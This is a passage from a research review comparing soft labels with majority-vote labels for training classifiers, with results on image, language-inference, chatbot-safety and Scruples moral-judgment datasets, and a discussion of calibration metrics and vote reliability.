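| MNIST, annotators unanimous | −0.4 | +1.6 | 0.175 | 0.181 |
| MNIST, annotators divided | −0.2 | +2.9 | 1.661 | 0.669 |
| Ambiguous, annotators unanimous | +14.8 | +4.0 | 0.266 | 0.262 |
| Ambiguous, annotators divided | +4.4 | +4.4 | 0.905 | 0.479 |

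Correcting the labels made a large difference only where many of the original labels were wrong. Soft labels improved accuracy in every row, although some of the gains on MNIST were small compared with the variation between training runs. Almost all of the improvement in KL divergence came from images that annotators disagreed on. A dataset with more of these items should therefore show a larger average gain, whatever its subject. If moral datasets show larger gains, greater annotator disagreement would be the first explanation to rule out.

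A model generated the original labels of Ambiguous-MNIST, and they were a poor substitute for people's votes. For one of the other networks, the rank correlation between its confidence on an image and the share of annotators unsure about it was −0.72 after training on soft labels, −0.38 after training on majority labels, and −0.10 after training on the model-generated labels. Pavlovic and colleagues limit their finding about the model-generated labels to the method that produced them, and they warn that digits may not represent language or medical images.

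### One setup, three datasets

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) compared the two training targets, label distributions and majority-vote labels, on text and images. They used a pretrained network to turn each item into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, and trained only a small classifier on top, so both versions of each classifier received the same inputs. They chose the learning rate and other settings separately for each target, then trained each classifier with its best settings ten times from different random starting points.

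The three datasets were ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes for each sentence pair in natural language inference; POPQUORN, whose annotators rated texts on five levels of politeness; and 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H, selected to cover the range from agreement to strong disagreement.

| Dataset | Votes per item | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels | Reduction | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
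|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10H, selected | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% | 78.5% | 78.1% |

KL divergence fell by about 20% on average across the three datasets. The paper's abstract gives the average as 32%, which is the figure for the photographs alone. Accuracy rose only on ChaosNLI, and the small differences on the other two datasets could easily be due to chance.

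Soft labels also made the models' uncertainty follow people's disagreement more closely. The entropy correlation rose from 0.130 to 0.284 on ChaosNLI and from 0.353 to 0.493 on the photographs. The paper reports these as increases of 119% and 40%, but the absolute increases are nearly equal. On POPQUORN, the relative increase was 24%.

The percentage reductions in KL divergence are hard to compare across these datasets because even a perfect model would score above zero, by an amount that depends on the number of votes. With n votes spread over C plausible classes, its score averages roughly (C − 1)/(2n). This is about 0.01 on ChaosNLI, and it would be around 0.15 on POPQUORN if three of the five politeness levels were plausible for a typical text. After subtracting 0.15, the model's error on POPQUORN would fall from 0.28 to 0.21, a reduction of 25% instead of 16%.

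### Label smoothing, the free alternative

Collecting more votes costs money, and there is a free way to make a model less confident. Label smoothing mixes the majority label with a uniform distribution. With K classes and a smoothing strength α, the target for class k is

t(k) = (1 − α) × [1 if k is the majority class, otherwise 0] + α/K.

With three classes and α = 0.3, the majority class gets 0.8 and each of the others gets 0.1. At α = 0.5, the split is 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. If these labels worked as well as real votes, there would be no reason to pay for the votes.

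Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested this on ChaosNLI with DeBERTa, an 86-million-parameter language model already trained on single labels for natural language inference. Kohli trained the whole network further on 2,179 sentence pairs, tested it on 467 others, and repeated this with five random starting points.

| Training target | KL divergence | Entropy correlation | Accuracy |
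|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.226 | 0.487 | 76.9% |
| Smoothed, α = 0.1 | 0.182 | 0.487 | 76.2% |
| Smoothed, α = 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.483 | 76.4% |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.460 | 77.4% |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.446 | 77.5% |
| Soft label from 100 votes | 0.136 | 0.643 | 77.8% |

Smoothing at the best strength achieved more than half of the reduction in KL divergence without any extra votes. Much of the apparent benefit of soft labels in comparisons without a smoothing control may therefore come from lower confidence. But smoothing did not improve the entropy correlation. At a given strength, every smoothed target has the same entropy, so the model gets no information about which sentence pairs are ambiguous.

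Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found the same pattern on CIFAR-10H. Smoothing reduced KL divergence from 0.575 to 0.473, about halfway to the 0.356 reached with soft labels. But the entropy correlation fell from 0.290 with majority labels to 0.212 with smoothing, while soft labels raised it to 0.391.

Kohli then divided the test pairs into three groups by how much the annotators disagreed. The figures are KL divergences.

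| Training target | Least disagreement | Middle | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Soft label | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing beat soft labels on the most disputed pairs, because people's votes on those pairs are close to uniform. On the clearest pairs, its error was more than twice that of soft labels. A moral dataset made up almost entirely of dilemmas would therefore be a poor test of soft labels, since a constant guess near an even split could do just as well.

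Another simple correction is temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained model's logits by one constant, chosen on separate data. After this correction, the best smoothed model still did worse than the soft-label model, with a KL divergence of 0.161 against 0.127 and an entropy correlation of 0.494 against 0.654. The correction also required some heavily annotated data, because Kohli chose the constant using validation items with 100 votes each.

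The soft-label model was trained and scored on the same measure, using votes from the same people. To check whether this explained its advantage, Kohli built soft labels from 80 of the votes on each pair and scored the models against the other 20. The advantage remained, with a KL divergence of 0.171 against 0.212 for the best smoothed model and an entropy correlation of 0.577 against 0.417. The soft-label model's KL divergence rose from 0.136 to 0.171, which is about the increase that scoring against 20 votes instead of 100 would cause by itself.

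The gain also depends strongly on the model. Singh and colleagues found that soft labels reduced KL divergence by 13%, while Kohli found a 40% reduction on the same 3,113 sentence pairs. The most obvious difference is that Kohli retrained the whole network, while Singh and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed. In Kohli's further tests, the reduction was 59% for RoBERTa, a larger model, and 46% for a DeBERTa model that had not previously been trained on natural language inference.

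The gain in accuracy also varied by model. The main DeBERTa model gained 0.9 points, which could be chance. RoBERTa, which started with lower accuracy, gained 3.7 points, and the DeBERTa model without earlier training gained 5.5. Soft labels may therefore improve accuracy mainly when a model has not already learned the task well.

### How many annotators are enough?

Kohli simulated smaller panels by drawing fewer of the 100 votes for each training pair, building soft labels from them and training the model again for each panel size. The percentages show how much of the improvement from majority labels to 100-vote soft labels each panel size achieved.

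| Votes per training item | KL divergence | Share of improvement | Entropy correlation | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

Soft labels from three people gave most of the improvement in KL divergence, which levels off at around 10 votes. The entropy correlation needs 20 to 50 votes. According to Kohli, this is because KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the largest class, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the smaller classes, which a small panel often misses completely. The entropy of three votes correlates at 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 votes, compared with 0.74 for ten votes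 and 0.85 for twenty.

Adding a small constant to every vote count can partly make up for having few votes per item. With three classes, Kohli added one third of a vote to each, so a 10–0–0 result became roughly 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03. With ten votes per item, this brought KL divergence to 0.137, almost the same as with 100 votes, but the entropy correlation was still lower, at 0.617 against 0.640. With three votes per item, adding a whole vote per class made both scores worse than adding nothing.

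A real project would probably need more votes than these thresholds suggest, because Kohli used all 100 votes on the validation items to decide when to stop training. The thresholds also assume a fixed number of items. Someone with money for 20,000 votes could collect ten votes each on 2,000 items or three each on about 6,700, and Kohli's experiment does not compare these options. Pavlovic and colleagues' results with about six annotators per image fit the general pattern that small panels provide much of the benefit.

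### A check on content safety

Kohli repeated the panel-size experiment on DICES-990, a set of 990 chatbot conversations, each rated safe or unsafe by at least 58 people. These morally loaded labels are the closest thing to moral data in these comparisons, though they are not moral verdicts.

KL divergence fell from 0.323 with majority labels to 0.054 with soft labels from 58 votes, and the entropy correlation rose from 0.440 to 0.771. Soft labels from three votes achieved 90% of the improvement in KL divergence but only 62% of that in entropy correlation, similar to the results on ChaosNLI.

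The reduction in KL divergence on DICES was 83%, twice as large as on ChaosNLI. This gap should not be attributed to subject matter, since Kohli lists six differences between the two experiments, including the number of classes, the number of items, panel size and the model's earlier training. The majority label was also "unsafe" for 83.5% of the conversations. A model trained on such labels can assign very high probability to "unsafe" for nearly every conversation, and any target that lowers its confidence will then greatly reduce KL divergence. Kohli did not test label smoothing on DICES, so we don't know how much of the 83% reduction smoothing alone would have achieved.

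DICES records who cast each vote, so Kohli could also try Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates one true label per item. The method gave one label a probability above 99% on 92% of the conversations, although the raters had often disagreed. It did so by treating most "safe" votes as mistakes, estimating that raters recognised a truly safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time. With ten votes per item, its output had a KL divergence of 2.72 from the full distribution of votes, compared with 0.34 for the plain vote shares. Kohli acknowledges that this comparison assumes the distribution is the right target.

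### Sampled votes and other methods

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared soft labels with stochastic label sampling and multipass, both of which show the network one vote at a time. They trained an 18-layer image network from scratch on 8,000 of the CIFAR-10H photographs and tested it on the other 2,000. The table shows the cross-entropy between the network's predictions and people's votes on the test images, where lower is better.

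| Votes per training image | Soft labels | One vote drawn each epoch | Multipass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |
| All actual votes (about 51) | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.494 |

With all the actual votes, the methods performed about equally well and far better than majority labels, which gave 0.728. With simulated smaller panels, training on single drawn votes did better at every panel size. The gain was larger on images where the small panel's vote shares were further from the full distribution, which suggests that varying the labels makes it harder for the network to memorise a misleading soft label. Results also worsened steadily as the network kept each drawn vote for longer, from 0.503 with a new draw every epoch to 0.669 with one every 50 epochs, which supports this explanation.

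The evidence for an advantage with few votes is only suggestive. Each of the smaller panels had just five training runs, and no single comparison remains significant after correction for the number of tests. The soft-label score is worse with 50 simulated votes than with 25, probably by chance. Single votes still led at 50, so the results do not show a clear number of votes at which the advantage disappears.

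This experiment helps answer the question Pavlovic and colleagues raised about corrected labels. The control network was trained on the majority label from the same votes, so both targets had the same top answer except in ties. Soft labels still gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for majority labels. The gain is close to the one percentage point Peterson and colleagues reported, but it is about the size of the variation between runs.

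*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 14 training methods on six datasets. Training on individual annotations or on soft labels worked best across the different scores, and both did better than the paper's new objectives, which were designed to optimise such scores directly. *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) found that methods of this kind can also make models fairer than majority-vote training does, but only in certain configurations.

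### The dispute over calibration error

Some widely used scores seem to show that soft labels make a model worse. The most important is expected calibration error (ECE), which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins B by the probability of the model's top class. They then average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the N items:

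ECE = Σ (|B|/N) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|.

Calibration error usually counts an answer as right if it matches the majority label, which can penalize a model for matching the annotators' distribution. Suppose 60% of people say yes to each of 100 items and a model predicts 60% yes for each. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100% but its confidence is 60%, which gives a calibration error of 0.40. A model that predicted 100% yes for each item would have an error of zero.

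*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on the part of ChaosNLI drawn from SNLI, an older dataset. An "oracle" that outputs the annotators' actual label shares for each item had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of a RoBERTa model trained in the ordinary way. The error of such an oracle is always one minus the average share of the majority class, so the average majority here was 75%. On yes-or-no moral questions with nearly even splits, the oracle's error would approach 0.50.

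Baan and colleagues also tested an earlier proposal to bring models closer to human disagreement with temperature scaling. Scaling reduced RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between the model's distribution and the annotators' (half the sum of the absolute differences) only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling reduced the worst errors partly by making previously accurate predictions worse. For comparison, they built predictions from 20 randomly chosen votes per item, and these were much closer to the full distribution than the model's predictions, with or without scaling.

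Kohli's results show the reversal in trained models. Soft labels were better on every score that used the annotators' distribution, but their calibration error was 0.098, against 0.036 for majority labels. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment, however, soft labels had the lower calibration error (0.019 against 0.070), probably because people agree completely on most CIFAR-10H images. With little human disagreement to be counted as underconfidence, the score mainly reflects the majority-trained network's overconfidence when it is wrong.

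Calibration against majority labels is still useful to a platform that settles cases by panel vote, but it can't show whether a prediction of 60% means that 60% of people would say yes. To check that, Baan and colleagues recommend comparing the predicted distribution with the annotators' distribution on each item, which requires enough votes per test item to estimate the annotators' distribution reliably.

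### Limits of changing only the target

All these experiments score a model on how closely it matches the votes, regardless of why annotators voted as they did. If some annotators click carelessly on long sentences, a model that learns to predict a few stray votes on those sentences gets a better KL divergence and may get a better entropy correlation. Holding out some annotators, as Kohli did, does not fix this when the held-out annotators make the same kinds of mistakes. Pavlovic and colleagues' "unsure" option separates some doubt from firm disagreement, but none of the comparisons used repeat labels from the same annotators to measure how often people contradict themselves.

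The choice of items also inflates the results. ChaosNLI contains only sentence pairs on which no more than three of the first five annotators had agreed, and Singh and colleagues deliberately picked photographs with a wide range of disagreement. The average gain should be smaller on ordinary data, where more items are unanimous. Some of these papers report very low p-values, but these come from retraining on the same dataset with different random seeds. They show that the result is not an accident of one training run, but are little evidence that it would hold for different items or annotators.

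Most of the models are small classifiers. Singh and colleagues and Kohli both leave large generative language models to future work, and it is unclear whether 10 or 20 votes per item would be right for those models. No one measured whether people make better decisions with a model that reproduces the spread of opinion. A lower KL divergence might help a moderator who needs to know which posts are contentious, but testing this would require a separate experiment.

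The main obstacle to determining whether the method helps more on moral data is that the gain varies so much for other reasons. It was 13% or 40% on the same sentence pairs depending on the model, and 83% on conversations with a lopsided majority label. Comparing one of these figures with a result from a moral dataset would therefore provide little evidence about the effect of moral content. In a fair test, the same annotators would answer a moral and a non-moral question about the same items, with equally many votes on each, and the same model would be trained on both, with label smoothing as a control. The test would also have to compare items with equal levels of disagreement, because otherwise a larger gain might only mean that the moral question produced more disagreement.

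## Training on distributions of moral verdicts in Scruples

Lourie and colleagues proposed the Dirichlet-multinomial loss for *SCRUPLES*, their dataset of moral judgments, and compared it on that dataset with training on majority labels, soft labels and vote counts. Because the labels are moral verdicts, this is the closest moral counterpart to the experiments on photographs and sentence pairs. Training on the votes rather than the majority label improved the models' predictions, but it closed only about 5% to 10% of the gap between a majority-trained model and the best score that Lourie and colleagues estimated to be possible.

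### Anecdotes and pairs of actions

The anecdotes come from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers answer in the comments, using one of five standard abbreviations. Lourie and colleagues collected 32,766 anecdotes posted between November 2018 and April 2019, with 626,714 verdicts. The median anecdote has eight verdicts, but the mean is 19 because some posts attracted far more comments.

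| Class | Meaning | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The person telling the story is in the wrong | 29.8% |
| Other | Someone else in the story is in the wrong | 54.4% |
| Everybody | Everyone involved is in the wrong | 4.8% |
| Nobody | No one is in the wrong | 8.9% |
| Info | The reader needs more information | 2.1% |

In one anecdote, the author has kept quiet about a friend who is cheating on his wife, and has started to feel bad for her. Seven readers blamed the author and eight blamed someone else, so the majority label is "other". Dividing the counts by 15 gives the soft label (0.47, 0.53, 0, 0, 0). If one reader had switched from "other" to "author", the majority label would have changed to "author", but the two nonzero values in the soft label would each have changed by only about 0.07.

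Majority labels also exaggerate how common the most frequent verdict is. "Other" received 54% of the verdicts but is the majority label of about 69% of the anecdotes in the development set, which researchers use for tuning. Lourie and colleagues do not give the 69% figure, but it follows from the macro F1 of 0.164 that they report for always predicting the most common class. If that class has a share s of the labels, its F1 is 2s/(1 + s) and the other four classes score zero, so 2s/(1 + s) = 5 × 0.164 and s = 0.69. (The 54% gives more weight to heavily discussed anecdotes, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable.) A model trained on majority labels therefore learns that blaming someone else is more common than it is, and gets few examples of the verdicts that are rarely the majority label.

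The other part of the dataset, called Dilemmas, contains 10,000 pairs of actions. Lourie and colleagues extracted short descriptions of actions from the titles of the anecdotes and paired them at random. For each pair, five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, chose the less ethical action. Pairs in the development and test sets got five extra votes each, which helped to estimate how well people do at the task.

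Some pairs are easy. All five workers thought that ordering more food than everyone else when another person was paying was worse than threatening someone who was harassing the author at a poker table. But workers split 2–3 on whether it was worse to be hurt that a friend had an abortion or to make a roommate pay to eat the household's food. The random pairing makes many comparisons odd, and Lourie and colleagues observed that often neither action is clearly worse. A split vote in Dilemmas may therefore reflect weak preferences rather than opposed convictions.

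### Estimating the best possible score

A cross-entropy of 1.03 is hard to interpret without knowing how low the score could go. Human performance, which is often the target, works badly here because a person gives one answer, not a distribution, so researchers cannot calculate a cross-entropy for them. They can calculate accuracy and F1, but these understate people's ability. If readers split 60/40 on an anecdote, a randomly chosen reader agrees with the majority only 60% of the time, however well they understand the story, while someone who knew the split could name the majority answer every time.

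Lourie and colleagues measured human macro F1 at 0.468 on the anecdotes and 0.807 on Dilemmas, and estimated the best possible scores at 0.682 and 0.848. A model could therefore predict the community's verdicts on the anecdotes better than individual people do and still score far below the best possible.

The estimate in Scruples, called BEST, is the expected score of an imaginary oracle. For each item, the oracle knows the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would pick each class, but not which annotators will vote. Its cross-entropy is therefore still above zero on items where people disagree.

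The true probabilities are unknown, so the method infers them from the votes. It first fits one Dirichlet distribution, with parameters α, to the vote counts of the whole dataset. This prior describes how the label distributions vary across items. The fit uses the same Dirichlet-multinomial probability as the training loss, but with a single α for all items instead of one predicted from each text.

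Next, the method combines the prior with each item's votes. If Y(c) people chose class c, the updated distribution is a Dirichlet with parameters α(c) + Y(c). The method draws a label distribution from this Dirichlet, scores the draw against the item's actual votes as though it were the oracle's prediction, and repeats this 2,000 to 10,000 times. The BEST score is the average over draws and items.

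For cross-entropy, the average over draws can be written exactly. With N votes on an item and A as the sum of the α(c), the oracle's expected score is

Σ [Y(c)/N] × [ψ(A + N) − ψ(α(c) + Y(c))],

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of log Γ. For whole numbers, the difference between two values of ψ is a short sum of fractions. Suppose the prior for a pair of actions is α = (1, 1) and the vote is 3–2. The updated parameters are (4, 3), so the expected penalty is 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 0.617 for each vote in the majority and 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 0.950 for each vote in the minority. The weighted average is 0.750.

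| Votes | Updated parameters | Entropy of the five votes | Oracle's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | (6, 1) | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| 4–1 | (5, 2) | 0.500 | 0.583 |
| 3–2 | (4, 3) | 0.673 | 0.750 |
| Average | | 0.391 | 0.500 |

The average gives the rows equal weight because this prior makes them equally likely, counting 0–5 with 5–0 and so on. The entropy of the votes, 0.391, would be an unfair target because a model could reach it only by predicting which five people happened to vote, as well as how people in general divide. The oracle's 0.500 is close to the 0.495 that Lourie and colleagues report for the development set of Dilemmas, so the splits there probably vary about as much as this prior implies, with roughly a third of the pairs unanimous among five workers.

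Lourie and colleagues tested the method on simulated votes, where they knew the oracle's true score. For cross-entropy, the error was 0.1% on data resembling the anecdotes, 1.1% with only three annotators per item, and 0.4% when the label distributions came from a mixture of Dirichlets instead of a single Dirichlet. The method also assumes that annotators vote independently and that the number of votes is unrelated to the verdict. The simulated votes met both conditions, so the tests did not measure how much violating them would harm the estimates.

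Such estimates may be less reliable on real data. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, compared several estimators on GoEmotions, a dataset with about 3.4 annotators per text. With the labels grouped into seven classes, the estimated lowest possible error rate ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the estimator. Inoshita also found that a single Dirichlet prior, like the one in BEST, could not describe a mixture of nearly unanimous and evenly split items. The anecdotes have more votes per item, which should make their estimate more stable, but half of them have eight votes or fewer.

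### How much the votes helped

Lourie and colleagues fine-tuned the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models, on each target. They tried 32 configurations for each combination of model and target to find the best settings. The table gives cross-entropy against the soft labels of the development set.

| Training target | Anecdotes, BERT | Anecdotes, RoBERTa | Dilemmas, BERT | Dilemmas, RoBERTa |
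|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.081 | 1.043 | 0.604 | 0.578 |
| Soft label | 1.053 | 1.027 | 0.594 | 0.570 |
| Vote counts | 1.074 | 1.045 | 0.598 | 0.570 |
| Dirichlet-multinomial | 1.059 | 1.027 | 0.595 | 0.570 |
| BEST | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

On the anecdotes, RoBERTa trained on majority labels had a cross-entropy of 1.043, which is 0.308 above the BEST score of 0.735. Soft labels lowered its cross-entropy by 0.016, or 5% of that gap. On Dilemmas, they lowered it by 0.008, or 10% of a gap of 0.083. For BERT, the reductions were 8% of the gap on the anecdotes and 9% on Dilemmas. The gap between a model's score and the BEST score is an estimate of the model's average KL divergence from the true label distributions, so these percentages are also approximate reductions in KL divergence. They are smaller than the reductions on sentence pairs.

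The percentages depend on BEST, but a moderate error in its estimate would not change the conclusion for the anecdotes. If the lowest possible score were 0.65, soft labels would have closed 4% of the gap, and if it were 0.85, they would have closed 8%. The figure for Dilemmas is more sensitive to error. If the lowest possible score were 0.54 instead of 0.495, the share would be 21%.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the models' difficulty in understanding the stories. Predicting the overall class frequencies for every anecdote would score roughly 1.13, and the majority-trained RoBERTa closed only about a quarter of the gap between that baseline and the BEST score. On Dilemmas, where predicting 50/50 scores 0.693, it closed more than half. Lourie and colleagues similarly conclude that long narratives are a bigger obstacle than basic ethical judgments. Their models could process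 at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), while the average anecdote has about 410 words and punctuation marks, so the models would have missed the end of many longer stories.

### What the gain consists of

Lourie and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every model before scoring it, so the gains in the table do not come simply from making the models less confident overall.

On the anecdotes, though, a single constant cannot correct a model that has learned the wrong class frequencies. Majority-vote labels overrepresented "other" and underrepresented the rarer verdicts in training, and soft labels corrected this. Some of the gain may therefore come from better overall frequencies rather than better predictions about particular stories. A control that adjusted each class separately would show how much. Soft labels also helped on Dilemmas, where this explanation does not apply because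 Lourie and colleagues paired the actions at random, so neither position is favoured.

Training on vote counts did worse than training on soft labels on the anecdotes with both models, and with RoBERTa it did slightly worse than training on majority labels. Lourie and colleagues suggest this is because summing the votes gives heavily discussed anecdotes so much weight. The Dirichlet-multinomial loss caps that extra weight, which may be why it matched soft labels with RoBERTa.

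The Dirichlet-multinomial loss did not beat ordinary soft labels in any column, though these scores do not measure the quality of its extra output, the concentration. The best RoBERTa model with this loss trained for two epochs on the anecdotes, compared with ten for majority labels and eight for soft labels. The shorter training would fit the concern that the loss makes a network overconfident once it starts memorising its training items, but the models also had very different learning rates.

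The results for macro F1 on the development set are less consistent. For RoBERTa on the anecdotes, soft labels raised it from 0.278 to 0.346, the Dirichlet-multinomial loss raised it to 0.296, and vote counts lowered it to 0.239. For BERT, soft labels lowered it from 0.218 to 0.212. On Dilemmas, each model's scores were within 0.007 of each other.

This unevenness is unsurprising because macro F1 gives each of the five classes a fifth of the weight, and some are rarely the majority label. An improvement from 0 to 0.34 on one rare class would account for the entire rise from 0.278 to 0.346. The majority-trained RoBERTa scored 0.305 on the test set, 0.027 higher than on the development set, with the same training. The Dirichlet-multinomial model scored 0.302 on the test set, so its apparent advantage did not hold there.

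### Whether the gain exceeds the noise

The appendix to *SCRUPLES* lists the settings that Lourie and colleagues searched and those they chose, but it reports no repeated runs from different random starting points and no significance tests for the comparison of targets. Each figure comes from one tuned model. Lourie and colleagues also used the same development set to choose the settings, fit the temperature and compare the results, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

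Scruples reports test scores only for training on majority labels and training with the Dirichlet-multinomial loss. With RoBERTa, the loss lowered cross-entropy from 1.046 to 1.030 on the anecdotes and from 0.577 to 0.566 on Dilemmas, closing 5% and 14% of the gap to BEST. With BERT, cross-entropy fell from 1.086 to 1.063 and from 0.606 to 0.593. The loss therefore also improved scores on new items in all four cases.

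The development results for Dilemmas roughly indicate how noisy the comparisons are. Vote counts and soft labels are effectively the same target there, so any difference between them must come from the hyperparameter search or from random variation in training. The difference in cross-entropy was zero to three decimals for RoBERTa but 0.004 for BERT, which is half of RoBERTa's gain from soft labels and 40% of BERT's. Two comparisons are too few to estimate an error range, but they show that the small differences among the three methods that use all the votes mean little. The advantage over majority labels is more believable because it appeared with both models and on both kinds of data.

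Lourie and colleagues also did not include a label-smoothing control, although smoothing alone produced much of the improvement in KL divergence in Kohli's experiment. Temperature scaling has some of the same effect, but it is applied after training and does not change what the network learns. They also did not report an entropy correlation, so their results do not show whether the models learned from soft labels which stories divide readers.

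Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, trained RoBERTa to predict the share of annotators outside the majority in five datasets, including Dilemmas. The mean squared error was highest on Dilemmas, at 0.165, against 0.056 to 0.114 on data about offensiveness, social norms, sentiment and politeness. But when five people choose between two actions, the share outside the majority can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4, so always guessing 0.2 would give an error of at most 0.04. Either the training failed on Dilemmas or the labels had a different scale, so the figure is not good evidence that moral disagreement is unusually hard to predict.

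### How far to trust the votes

Anyone can comment on the forum, and there is no reason to think that commenters are typical even of its readers. Text-matching rules then sort the comments into five classes of verdict. When Lourie and colleagues checked 625 comments by hand, the rules had an average F1 of 92% across the classes. The rules had misclassified 9% of the comments they counted as "author", which amounts to nearly 3% of all verdicts. Such errors make some anecdotes with unanimous verdicts look divided, and a model trained on soft labels learns to reproduce these errors.

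A bigger concern is that the votes may not be independent. On the forum, a program waits 18 hours and then adopts the verdict in the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes), according to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022). Lourie and colleagues counted direct replies instead of using these scores. The form for writing a reply appears above the existing replies, so people can answer without reading any, but they can also scroll down and read them first.

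Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, measured how seeing the split in other people's verdicts affects a person's own judgment. They recruited 2,159 people online and asked each to judge two of 135 dilemmas from the same forum and rate their confidence. Some participants then saw what share of the forum's users agreed with them, while a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then answered again. A judgment counted as weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident. This happened to 5.3% of judgments in the control group and 15.9% among those who saw the split. Minority judgments weakened 27.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for majority judgments.

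Reddit comments probably have a similar effect, in which case the soft labels understate the minority's share. The size of the effect is uncertain. Chen and colleagues' participants had already committed to a verdict, so they may have been harder to sway than a reader who sees the comments before deciding. But the researchers also deliberately included many divisive posts and showed the percentages to people who might not otherwise have looked at them, which could have made the effect larger than it is on Reddit.

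Influence among voters would also affect the BEST score. If early comments sway later ones, the final split depends partly on who commented first. The oracle has access to that split, but no model could predict it from the story alone. The lowest cross-entropy a model could reach would then be above 0.735, and soft labels would have closed more than 5% of the reachable gap.

The workers who judged the pairs of actions could not see one another's answers, but Lourie and colleagues selected them partly by how well they agreed with other workers. Before contributing, workers had to pass a check with MACE, a statistical method that estimates each annotator's reliability by comparing their answers with everyone else's. MACE assumes that each answer is either correct or spam, so it can rate a worker with unusual but sincere moral views as unreliable.

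Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested MACE and similar methods on 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety and on a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers. Other quality checks had already identified the spammers in both datasets. The methods often removed people who disagreed with the rest instead of spammers. Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from real annotators, and those who did stand out tended to repeat one answer rather than answer at random. Once the methods had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved away from the genuine annotators' average. In experiments where the annotators' true competence was known, *NUTMEG* (2025) similarly found that traditional models can make systematic disagreement look like poor work.

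Lourie and colleagues do not report how many workers failed the check, so its effect on Dilemmas is unknown. If it removed dissenters, the votes would be more uniform than the workers' opinions were, and soft labels would add less. Researchers also cannot tell whether any groups are missing, because the dataset has no demographic information about the workers, as *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) points out.

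Lourie and colleagues explored whether a few underlying values could explain why workers disagreed. They asked another 1,000 people to judge the same 20 pairs and fitted a model in which each person's position on one or more hidden traits determines how likely they are to choose each action. If some people cared mostly about harm and others about fairness, for example, a person's answers to different pairs should be related. The model with hidden traits explained the answers little better than one that treated them as unrelated.

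This might mean that the disagreement in Dilemmas has little to do with stable moral outlooks, which would weaken the case for treating it as considered dissent, but the test was very demanding. Twenty pairs allow about a million patterns of answers, and a perfect fit was defined by a model that memorises each of the 1,000 people's answers. Even a correct model of their values would have fallen well short. Lourie and colleagues also say the answers were hard to explain partly because the actions were paired at random.

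### Later results on the same data

There is little newer evidence on training with Scruples distributions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, many times the size of RoBERTa, and compared their answer probabilities with the human votes.

| Model | Dilemmas, before fine-tuning | Dilemmas, after fine-tuning |
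|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 |
| RoBERTa, soft labels (Lourie and colleagues) | | 0.570 |

All three models improved in cross-entropy, but two still scored worse than the 0.693 they would get by always predicting 50/50, and none came close to the older and smaller RoBERTa. Poor calibration must partly explain this, because temperature scaling can always bring a two-class model to 0.693 or below. Dividing the logits by a large enough constant makes every prediction close to 50/50. GPT-4o, which Senthilkumar and colleagues did not fine-tune, scored 0.669. They state that the fine-tuned Mistral was on a par with it, based on a score of 0.6699 in their text, but their table lists 0.6999, and only the table's figure agrees with the percentage change they report.

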